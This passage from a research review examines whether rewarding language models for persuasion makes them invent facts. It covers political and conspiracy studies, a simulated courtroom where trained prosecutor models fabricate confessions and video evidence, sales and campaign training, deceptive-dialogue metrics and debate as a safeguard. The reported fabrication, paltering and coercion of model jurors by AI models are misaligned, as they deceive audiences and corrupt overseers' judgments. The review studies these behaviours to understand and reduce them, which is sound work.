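True claims more than tripled, and false claims rose more than sevenfold. If accuracy had stayed at 84 percent, 22.5 claims would have included about 3.6 false ones. A little under half of the increase in false claims therefore came from making more claims, and the rest came from lower accuracy.

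These counts are approximate because they are products of averages. The most persuasive conversations also came disproportionately from certain models and prompts, so the table doesn't show how making any single model more persuasive would change it.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

False claims might accompany persuasion because they are a by-product of trying to supply more facts, or because they persuade people better than the available true claims. Hackenburg and colleagues favor the by-product explanation and offer two pieces of evidence for it.

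In one experiment, researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157).

But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more inaccurate claim in every 40. Either the model still mostly avoided inventing facts, or it was already inventing almost as many without the instruction. A change that small could not have shown much about how persuasive invented facts are.

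The other piece of evidence is a regression across all the experimental conditions. It predicts the average change of opinion in each condition from the average numbers of total and inaccurate claims. With the total held constant, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim. None of the studies produced a positive coefficient on inaccurate claims, which would have suggested that false claims persuade better than true ones.

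In the third study, the coefficients were 0.31 for claims in general and −0.30 for inaccurate ones, so adding an accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points and adding an inaccurate one with a gain of only 0.01. Taken literally, these figures mean that listeners gave false claims almost no weight, which would be surprising because readers in other experiments rarely catch errors.

A more likely explanation is that the conditions differed in other ways. Grok-3 made the most false claims in that study and was among the less persuasive models, perhaps because it argued less well. This problem is worse in the part of the first study that compared 13 models of very different sizes, where the coefficient on inaccurate claims was −3.45. The smallest models made more mistakes and also argued badly. The regression doesn't support the idea that false claims make a model more persuasive,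 but it can't isolate their effect either.

A much smaller experiment came closer to testing invented numbers directly. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), Jasper Timm, Chetan Talele and Jacob Haimes had 33 people debate with GPT-4o-mini, which in some debates used fabricated statistics, arguments tailored to the person, or both. The combination had a 51 percent chance of shifting a participant's position, compared with 32 percent for fixed arguments written by people. But the more successful arguments were also interactive and personal, and 33 people are too few to separate those effects from the effect of the fabricated statistics.

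A persuasion reward could increase false claims whether those claims help persuade people or are only a by-product. If they are only a by-product, a developer could remove them and lose little persuasive power. If they help persuade people, removing them would make the model less persuasive, so anyone training for persuasion would have a reason to leave them in.

### When the facts favor the other side

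Most of the political positions in these studies have respectable arguments, so a model can usually find true claims to support either side. Conspiracy theories are a harder test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated check classed 91 percent of the theories as false.

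The first three experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version with its safeguards removed, and another used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third experiment instead told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table counts a claim as false if it supported the model's assigned side and scored below 40 out of 100 in an automated fact-check.

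| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for → arguing against | False claims, arguing for → arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | +13.6 → −12.1 | 26.5% → 11.8% |
| Standard, free to invent | +11.9 → −12.9 | 22.8% → 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 → −11.0 | 5.9% → 4.0% |

When GPT-4o was free to make things up, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. One participant initially gave a 49 percent chance that the government was controlling people's behavior with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after a second conversation in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims.

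Telling the model to be accurate cut the persuasive effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by more than 60 percent but made no significant difference to debunking. Accuracy changed substantially, while the number of checkable claims stayed about the same, at roughly 12 per conversation. This is better evidence than anything in the political studies that false claims can contribute to persuasion, although that seems to hold only where the truth doesn't support the conclusion.

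A little under half of the drop came from the accurate model failing to argue its side. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't try, and it often argued against the theory instead. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, while the others raised it by roughly 8 points on average. The remainder of the drop came from the model's arguments being less effective when it did argue for the theory.

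Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for each experiment instead of randomly assigning them to the truthful or inventive version, which weakens the comparison. Participants in the third experiment were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The team did not preregister the third experiment separately and describes its results as exploratory. The fall from 11.9 to 4.6 points is too large to be due to chance, but differences between the participants might explain some of it.

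### Persuading with true statements

Even when the model was told to be accurate, an effect of 4.6 points remained. Some of it may come from the 6 percent of claims that were still false. But in the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief by 5.1 points. In the two experiments where the model was allowed to invent claims, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average conversation.

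Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, such as stressing suggestive facts without their context. A model arguing that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals could mention two true facts that are not evidence for the theory: governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and the US Army once released a chemical tracer over American cities.

A model that switched from inventing facts to paltering (misleading people with true statements) would also look accurate in the political studies. It would in fact be inventing fewer specifics, so it would count against the narrow theory that training for human agreement makes models invent them, but it would not ease the broader worry about persuasion.

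Participants also preferred the conversations that misled them. In the first experiment, they gave the model 6.2 out of 10 for telling them new things when it promoted a theory and 5.1 when it debunked one. They also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would have rewarded the less accurate side. Costello and colleagues point out that everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable, so the debunking model challenged their judgment and the promoting model confirmed it. The ratings may reflect a liking for agreement more than for invented facts.

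### Newer models

The newest model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study dates from the spring of 2025. Costello and colleagues ran a fourth experiment on four later models, again allowing them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
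| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the four models shifted people's beliefs at least as much as GPT-4o had, while stating far more falsehoods. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and reduced people's belief in it. Greater capability evidently doesn't make a model refuse to mislead, but a developer can build a capable model that usually refuses.

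The percentages overstate how much evidence the models invented, because a sentence that only asserts the conspiracy theory also counts as a false claim. The share of false claims was about twice as high for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro as for Claude, but neither was more persuasive than Claude. This is weak evidence that false claims are a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion, since the comparison covers only a handful of models that differ in many other ways. It is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that extra falsehood brings no extra persuasion.

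The fourth experiment also had participants write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory had little effect, and the gains of 8 to 9 points for Claude and Grok fell just short of significance. People seem to be more careful about what they would say in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe. If that holds for real posts, rewarding a model based on what people are willing to repeat under their own names would favor accuracy more than rewarding it based on what they say they believe.

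### Elections, and the limits of the evidence

*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025) also found that accuracy depended on the side a model defended. Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, as they did in the British studies. In all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

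Costello and colleagues cite that work among studies that found little evidence of falsehood, which is compatible with a gap in accuracy between the two sides if most claims on both sides were accurate. But the gap is hard to explain by the reward alone. Two models with the same goal can differ in accuracy because of the material they have learned about each candidate. A developer who trained a model to win votes for both sides could therefore see false claims rise faster on one side than on the other.

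In all of these experiments, the models were following instructions to persuade. The experiments did not measure how many false claims an ordinary assistant would make if someone simply asked it what net zero would cost, or whether it would try to change that person's mind. The 30 percent error rate in the most persuasive British conversations therefore shows what could happen if a campaign used these models to persuade people, but it is a poor guide to how accurately the same models answer ordinary questions.

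The participants were also unusual. They were paid, and they stayed for about seven turns although they could leave after two. Reweighting the British sample to match the census for age, sex and education made almost no difference, but it couldn't correct for differences in willingness to discuss tax policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations. If most users left after a message or two, a model rewarded for changing their minds could make only a few claims, and would be less likely to run out of true ones.

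## Training models directly to change beliefs, sell or win votes

The political experiments used the persuasion reward only to choose among replies, but training can change the replies themselves. Several groups have now trained models to change beliefs, make sales or win votes, nearly always with other language models as the audience. The largest effect on invented facts was in a simulated courtroom.

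### A prosecutor whose juror cannot check

Wei and colleagues built their courtroom from the records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case comes with a numbered list of evidence. The prosecutor is a small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and the juror is a larger Qwen model. The prosecutor has the whole list, but the juror doesn't. The researchers trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. One line in the prosecutor's instructions told it to be honest about what it presented.

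The neutral version of the juror started at a 50 percent probability of guilt. The stubborn version started at 10 percent, with instructions to discount vague arguments and hold out for "compelling, specific, and well-supported proof of guilt."

Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 0.49 on average. After 100 training steps, the average rise was 0.86, close to the maximum possible rise of 0.9. For Qwen3-8B, the average rise went from 0.37 to 0.86. Meanwhile, invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six.

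This count comes closer than most to measuring invented specifics. An automated auditor compared each argument with the evidence list and counted only claims that introduced a person, object, document, date or number found nowhere in the case. It did not count unjustified inferences or distortions of real evidence, and it was instructed to leave out doubtful cases. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its verdicts on 30 trials. They checked only whether a strategy appeared at all, which is easier to judge than how many facts a prosecutor invented.

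One test case concerns a sailor's stolen clothes, which a constable found under a bed. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45 percent, noting that there was no confession or eyewitness to the theft. The trained prosecutor model then invented a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video showing both men entering the house at 8:17 p.m. The trial took place before 1914, when such a video could not have existed. The juror had identified the missing evidence, so the model could invent a confession that met the objection exactly.

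The trained models also invented evidence when they had little to gain. In a forgery case, Qwen3-8B invented a document examiner, bank records and a sworn confession when the juror was already 92 percent sure of guilt.

By the end of training, the prosecutor invented at least one fact in 73 percent of trials with the neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the stubborn one. This fits the prediction that an audience that resists from conviction alone will lead to more invented facts. But the stubborn juror was also told to demand specific proof, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of stubbornness.

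Unlike Naboulsi's citation study, this experiment tested the effect of a reward. The model was rewarded for changing beliefs while the evidence and test cases stayed the same, so a lack of information can't explain the increase. The trained prosecutors also invented more claims than before training when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, and Qwen3-8B more than doubled its count. Still, this juror had instructions to trust all evidence, so the experiment shows that a belief reward can lead models to invent facts when invented facts are unusually effective.

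### Which arguments moved the juror

To find out what the reward favored, Wei and colleagues had the two models argue 8,800 trials under varied instructions, some of which allowed only one strategy, such as storytelling. The auditor recorded which of 42 strategies appeared in each trial. The team classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones included distortion, such as inventing or misrepresenting evidence, and coercion, such as dictating the verdict.

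A simple correlation between a strategy and the juror's final belief would be misleading, because some cases are easier to win and some instructions produce better arguments. The researchers therefore removed both influences before correlating what was left:

adjusted correlation = Corr(x − a_x − b_x, y − a_y − b_y)

Here x is 1 if the strategy appears in a trial and 0 if it doesn't, and y is the juror's final probability of guilt. The a terms capture the effect of the model and its instructions, and the b terms that of the case. A positive value means the juror tended to end up with a higher probability of guilt when the prosecutor used the strategy, allowing for those differences.

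Misrepresentation, belief coercion and invented evidence had some of the highest correlations with belief change of all 42 strategies. Training also increased these three strategies the most, as expected from the covariance argument. But logical appeals and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) also correlated with larger changes in belief.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the reward doesn't distinguish between acceptable and misaligned strategies, so training settles on whichever high-reward strategies are easiest to find. Another possible reason is that a model that already reasons logically in most trials has little room to do so more often, while one that invents about one fact per trial can easily invent six. The amount of real evidence available to cite is also limited.

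These correlations don't prove that inventing facts made the prosecutors more convincing. A prosecutor that argues forcefully might both reason better and invent more. Some of the coercion may also work mainly on models. For example, the prosecutor in the theft case said the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90 percent, which would be odd to tell a human juror but is a useful hint for a model that has to output a probability.

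### Whether the prosecutor could recognize its inventions

To tell deception from hallucination, Wei and colleagues collected 100 invented claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the model at each of these stages whether each claim was a fact about the case.

The researchers asked the model in two ways. In the direct version, the model received the case, the evidence and the claim, but not the earlier argument. In the in-role version, the researchers replayed the trial until just before the invention, then had a judge interrupt and require a truthful answer for the record.

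Inventions from later in training were easier to recognize, probably because a surprise confession is more blatant than a small embellishment. A model at any given stage accepted fewer of them as true than early ones. But training also made the models worse at recognizing the same inventions, and they made more mistakes while playing their role than when asked directly. Some of the fabrication was therefore hallucination by the team's definition, even though the model had the evidence list in its prompt.

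Every claim in this test was false, so the decline could also have come from the prosecutors becoming more likely to answer "true". They had just spent 100 training steps presenting claims as established facts, which could have given them that habit without affecting their ability to compare a claim with a list.

### Remedies tested in the courtroom

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable and which were forbidden, with definitions of all 42. They also tried fine-tuning it on 614 trials argued without any misaligned strategy, written either by the same model or by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. In the third approach, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy the auditor found in a trial.

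| Remedy | When measured | Fewer misaligned strategies, Qwen3-4B | Fewer misaligned strategies, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Before persuasion training | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Instructions and its own clean examples | Before persuasion training | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before persuasion training | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Instructions and penalty | After 200 training steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
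| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 training steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The improvements in the first three rows faded once the researchers trained the models on belief change alone, though models previously trained to imitate GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better than the others. In an assault case, Qwen3-4B listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and wrote that it would make no false claims. The same passage included a plan to present a new letter, which the model then dated November 1, 1849, and described as written a week before the assault. The evidence contained no such letter, and the assault took place on November 3.

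The penalty worked better because it made the reward depend on the evidence list. The same Qwen model that had rewarded the inventions as a juror without the list could find them as an auditor with it. This supports the explanation suggested by the experiments on human ratings, whose results depended heavily on whether the rater could see the facts.

Prosecutors trained with the penalty were less persuasive than those trained on belief alone. Qwen3-4B's effect on the juror grew by 27.3 percent with the penalty, compared with about 76 percent under the original reward and instructions. Qwen3-8B's grew by 26.0 percent, compared with about 132 percent. When the models were trained to imitate GPT-5.4-mini first, the gains with the penalty rose to 31.0 percent for Qwen3-4B and 48.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. In the theft case, a prosecutor trained this way won a conviction by the second round without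 the note or the video. It relied on the defendants' false denials and the clothes under the bed, and the juror finished that round at 82 percent.

Most of the reduction came from less coercion, while distortion, which includes invented evidence, was harder to remove. The penalty's design may have contributed. The penalty is 0.3 if the prosecutor invents anything at all, so a first invention increases the net reward if it raises the juror's probability by more than 0.3, and further inventions in the same trial add no penalty. Penalizing each false claim would remove that exemption, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

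Their last remedy addressed the prosecutors' possible ignorance of which evidence was real, by teaching them to separate real evidence from invented claims during persuasion training. The examples included paraphrases of real items and real items with one detail changed, so that the models couldn't rely on length or style. The prosecutors became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but the number of misaligned strategies per trial hardly changed. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies without significantly improving detection.

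This result is evidence that ignorance was not the main cause of the inventions. If the prosecutors had invented evidence only because they couldn't recognize it as invented, the lessons should have helped much more. But a model might be able to identify a false claim when asked about it and still fail to use that ability while writing.

The findings were similar for the larger Qwen3-14B, and the mitigations still worked with a juror from another developer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But all the trained prosecutors were far smaller than leading commercial models. Wei and colleagues cite a report by the testing company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics when negotiating with suppliers in a simulated business, so the general problem is not confined to small models. That report doesn't show how training on belief change would affect such a model's accuracy.

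### Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts

El and Zou trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over audiences simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. Some versions learned only by imitating the winning messages, while others also learned to predict the audience's comments, a method called text feedback.

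Campaign statements and posts were counted as "disinformation" if they contained a number or other quantitative claim missing from the source. This is a reasonable test for invented figures, though it would also flag a correct number the model reproduced from its training data. Texts in the sales task were checked for deceptive claims instead. The table gives the share of texts flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

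| Text and problem | Model | Before training | After imitating winners | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Sales pitches, misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Campaign statements, disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Campaign statements, disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
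| Social media posts, disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Social media posts, disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The 188.6 percent increase is a rise from about 17 posts with an added figure to about 49, out of 1,024. One article reported that at least 78 people had died in a bombing, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

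By contrast, the number of Llama's posts with an added figure fell from about 80 to about 57. Its posts also became more popular, winning about 52.4 percent of contests against the untrained model's posts after text feedback. A model can therefore gain approval while inventing fewer numbers. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by only a handful of texts, and the audience barely preferred the trained model's pitches.

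The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3 percent gain had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation. The abstract's election figures also mix results from two different models.

Campaign statements offer the most consistent evidence for the approval theory, since added figures increased in all four runs. But El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The average increase in campaign disinformation fell to zero. In posts, the average increase fell to 9.2 percent, and disinformation decreased in three of the four runs. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales still rose on average. In this experiment, the reward for invented numbers depended heavily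 on which audience the model simulated.

### Misleading a listener without inventing anything

Counting invented claims misses some of the ways a model can mislead. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one model play a persuader and another play a trusting listener, and measured what the listener came to believe. Their experiments included a charity fundraiser, a bargaining game, and the house seller and nutritionist that Wei and colleagues later borrowed.

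They call their measure belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of messages

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the listener's beliefs and the facts. If a house has no garage and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance it has one, the distance for that feature is 0.5. If a remark about ample parking raises that to 90 percent, the distance grows by 0.4, even if the remark is true. The measure therefore includes paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Its correlation with human ratings of deception was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false messages.

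This measure can miss invented facts, though, which is a serious gap. A nutritionist who makes up a trial showing that exercise boosts energy moves the patient's beliefs closer to the truth, because exercise does boost energy in this game. The measure would improve despite the invented trial.

The count of false messages is more relevant to this report. By an automated judge's count, the persuader gave false information in 39 percent of messages in the house task and 40 percent in the bargaining game, but only 19 percent as a nutritionist and 17 percent as a fundraiser. Abdulhai and colleagues did not separate invented details from simple false answers, such as claiming that a house had a garage.

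Ordinary assistant training had mixed effects. In the house task, the assistant versions of two Llama models misled buyers more than the pretrained versions, with misalignment scores of 0.49 against 0.37 for the smaller model and 0.67 against 0.20 for the larger. As nutritionists and fundraisers, the assistant versions misled people less. Assistant training combines several methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human approval, but it does suggest that the same training can make a model more accurate as an adviser and less accurate as a seller.

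Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the house task. When they rewarded only success, belief misalignment barely changed, at 0.44 compared with 0.42 for the pretrained model. That would count against the approval theory if the model had learned to sell, but its success score fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so this result is a poor test of the side effects of rewarding success.

Penalizing belief misalignment had a much larger effect. The best version scored 0.11 on misalignment, 77.6 percent below the standard assistant's 0.49, but its success score was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the success score at 0.52. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such a gain might be lost with further training on success alone.

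### How far simulated audiences stand in for people

Training on simulated audiences is spreading. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, a 2026 paper, describes a method that probes a simulated listener's beliefs throughout a conversation and rewards the model for changing them. These models were more persuasive than models rewarded only for the final outcome, including with listeners that were not used in training. If simulated listeners respond to different things than people do, such methods could teach models habits that human audiences would not have encouraged.

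El and Zou checked some of their results with people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales texts for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the simulated audience.

The close match is encouraging, but it covers only sales texts, where misrepresentation had risen from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. At those rates, one or two of the 49 pitches would contain a misleading claim, which is far too few to show how people react to such claims. The researchers also treated the 925 choices as independent, even though each person made about 24 of them. The result is therefore less certain than its reported significance suggests.

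The characters in the audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Using fictional characters isn't necessarily a problem if their combined choices resemble those of real shoppers or voters, but the results changed when El and Zou replaced them with demographic profiles.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared simulated and real changes of mind more directly. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change it. Each pair had one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

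The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They scored from 0.079 to 0.178 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.5, the newest model, scored highest, and GPT-4o-mini, which simulated El and Zou's audience, scored lowest. The models agreed with one another much more than with the people they were simulating.

Predicting whether a particular stranger will change their mind is difficult for anyone, so a simulated crowd with a low score may still be useful. For training, it matters more whether models and people respond to the same features of an argument. The table gives the odds ratio for each feature. A ratio above 1 means that replies with more of that feature were more likely to change the poster's mind.

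| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |

People and models both responded to longer replies and to links, so a simulated audience would probably share some of people's taste for detail and apparent evidence. Chen and colleagues also found that the models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as personal expertise and references to authorities. Training on a simulated audience might therefore reward replies that invent an expert more than human readers would. It might reward a confident tone less, since assertive words influenced only the people.

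Simulated listeners may also give in too easily. Nimet Beyza Bozdag and colleagues titled their 2026 paper on training models to persuade *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. Larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade, according to research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). A stronger juror model might have been swayed less in the Old Bailey trials, and a human juror would at least have wondered about the surveillance video. But greater intelligence would be of limited help to a juror that had to take all evidence on trust.

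The persuasion reward in the political studies was based on real people's changes of opinion, and it increased false claims much less than Wei and colleagues' training did. But it was only used to select among existing replies, while Wei and colleagues changed the model itself over 100 steps of reinforcement learning. These results don't show how much of the difference comes from whether people or a model reacted to the replies, and how much comes from the training method. A direct comparison would train the same persuader twice, once on people's reactions and once on a model's, and then check the claims each version makes.

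El and Zou point out that shoppers may soon leave purchases to AI agents. A seller's model would then be writing for another model, as it does when trained on a simulated audience. A buyer's agent that can't check product details would be like the juror without the evidence list, and the seller's model would have a similar incentive to invent those details.

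## Whether an opposing debater keeps persuasive models accurate

In the simulated courtroom, the prosecutor could invent a confession because nobody else who spoke had read the evidence. A defense lawyer with the same evidence could have told the juror that no confession existed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making such an opponent part of training. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question in a zero-sum game, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which side gave the most true and useful information. If the opponent can expose false claims, making them is a poor strategy.

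### Debate and consultancy

The added-claim model shows what the opponent has to achieve. Suppose a judge working alone notices a share d of false claims. An opponent points out a false claim with probability e, and the judge accepts the objection with probability b. The detection probability then becomes

d + (1 − d)eb

In the earlier example, a claim with a 30 percent chance of being true was worth adding when the judge caught 10 percent of false claims. If an opponent points out half of the false claims and the judge accepts 80 percent of those objections, detection rises to 46 percent and adding the claim loses 0.29 points on average. If the judge accepts only 30 percent, detection is about 24 percent and adding the claim again gains points on average. Debate therefore depends on the judge recognizing good objections as well as on the opponent making them.

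Irving and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this to work even for very long arguments. The judge doesn't have to check every step, because the opponent can point to the wrong one. In complexity theory terms, debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited computing time settle any question in a class called PSPACE, whereas a judge who checks answers directly can settle only questions in NP, which most theorists think is much smaller.

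In their first experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't make any up, so the experiment didn't test invention. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questions whether that holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

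Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues call this a worst-case version of RLHF. Ordinary assistants are right more often than that, and nobody assigns them a wrong answer to defend. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

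### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories and multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, the dataset used in the disputed reading experiment on human ratings. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified as exact. Most of the debaters and judges came from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy months after the first debates, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable.

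When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 repeated quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points. It was also worse at deceiving the judge. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled the judge 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges were paid annotators. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time.

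| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. The model judge chose the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were more persuasive.

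In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates, which neither of the other teams had done. The debates were again about stories the judge couldn't read. The reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's side, regardless of which answer was right. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points in debates, but training a consultant in the same way did not raise it.

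### Why persuasion helped in debates

These results seem to conflict with the political experiments, in which most changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is partly because the political studies checked individual claims, while the debate studies recorded whether the judge picked the right answer. A debater who used an invented fact to convince the judge of the right answer would count as a success. The political models also argued alone, as consultants do, and more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate too. The difference to explain is therefore between debate and consultancy.

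Three features could account for it: an opponent who exposes inventions, software that checks quotations, and an inherent advantage for the truth. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the software marked each quotation as verified if it appeared word for word in the story and unverified if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

A made-up example shows how the software and the opponent do different jobs. In a story, a spaceship turns back because of a fuel leak. A consultant who has to argue that the crew mutinied invents a quotation in which the engineer threatens to throw the captain out of the airlock. A judge who assumes quotations are real might expect one this clear for 60 percent of true answers and 5 percent of false ones. If that judge starts from even odds, the quotation makes them 92 percent sure that the crew mutinied.

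Now the software marks the line unverified. Suppose the judge thinks that 5 percent of honest consultants misquote the story and 30 percent of dishonest ones invent a line. The same quotation would lower the judge's estimate of the probability of a mutiny to 14 percent. The consultant would do better to quote a real line, such as one saying that the crew had stopped answering the captain. The software would mark that line verified, and the judge would learn that the intercom was broken only if an opponent said so.

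An opponent without the software could still object that the airlock line was invented. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a genuine line, and the judge couldn't tell which objection was true.

Khan and colleagues tested the software's contribution by letting the models use only arguments, only quotations, or both. With a model as judge, accuracy in both debate and consultancy was lowest with arguments alone, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone. So checked quotations help, but they can't explain why debate beats consultancy, since both had them. The test used only one level of persuasiveness, so it doesn't show whether more persuasive debaters would still have helped the judge without the software.

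The software may also have changed which speeches counted as persuasive. When Khan and colleagues selected speeches for persuasiveness, the chosen speeches contained more verified quotations, whichever model wrote them. The weaker debaters tended to use more fake ones. In the courtroom, by contrast, training for persuasion multiplied the inventions. Khan and colleagues' result fits the added-claim model, because the software's marks made inventions easy to recognize. Model judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations, despite their instructions.

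Arnesen and colleagues measured how much the opponent's replies matter by using double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side has seen the other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's benefit in this experiment came from the judge reading both sides. Khan and colleagues' model judges likewise did best after one or two rounds, and in the first round neither side had seen the other's case.

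Debaters' replies to each other may matter more during training. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but they did not in double consultancy as the consultants became more skilled. However, the consultants had been trained only to argue alone. A fairer test would train two models to argue opposing sides without letting them respond to each other.

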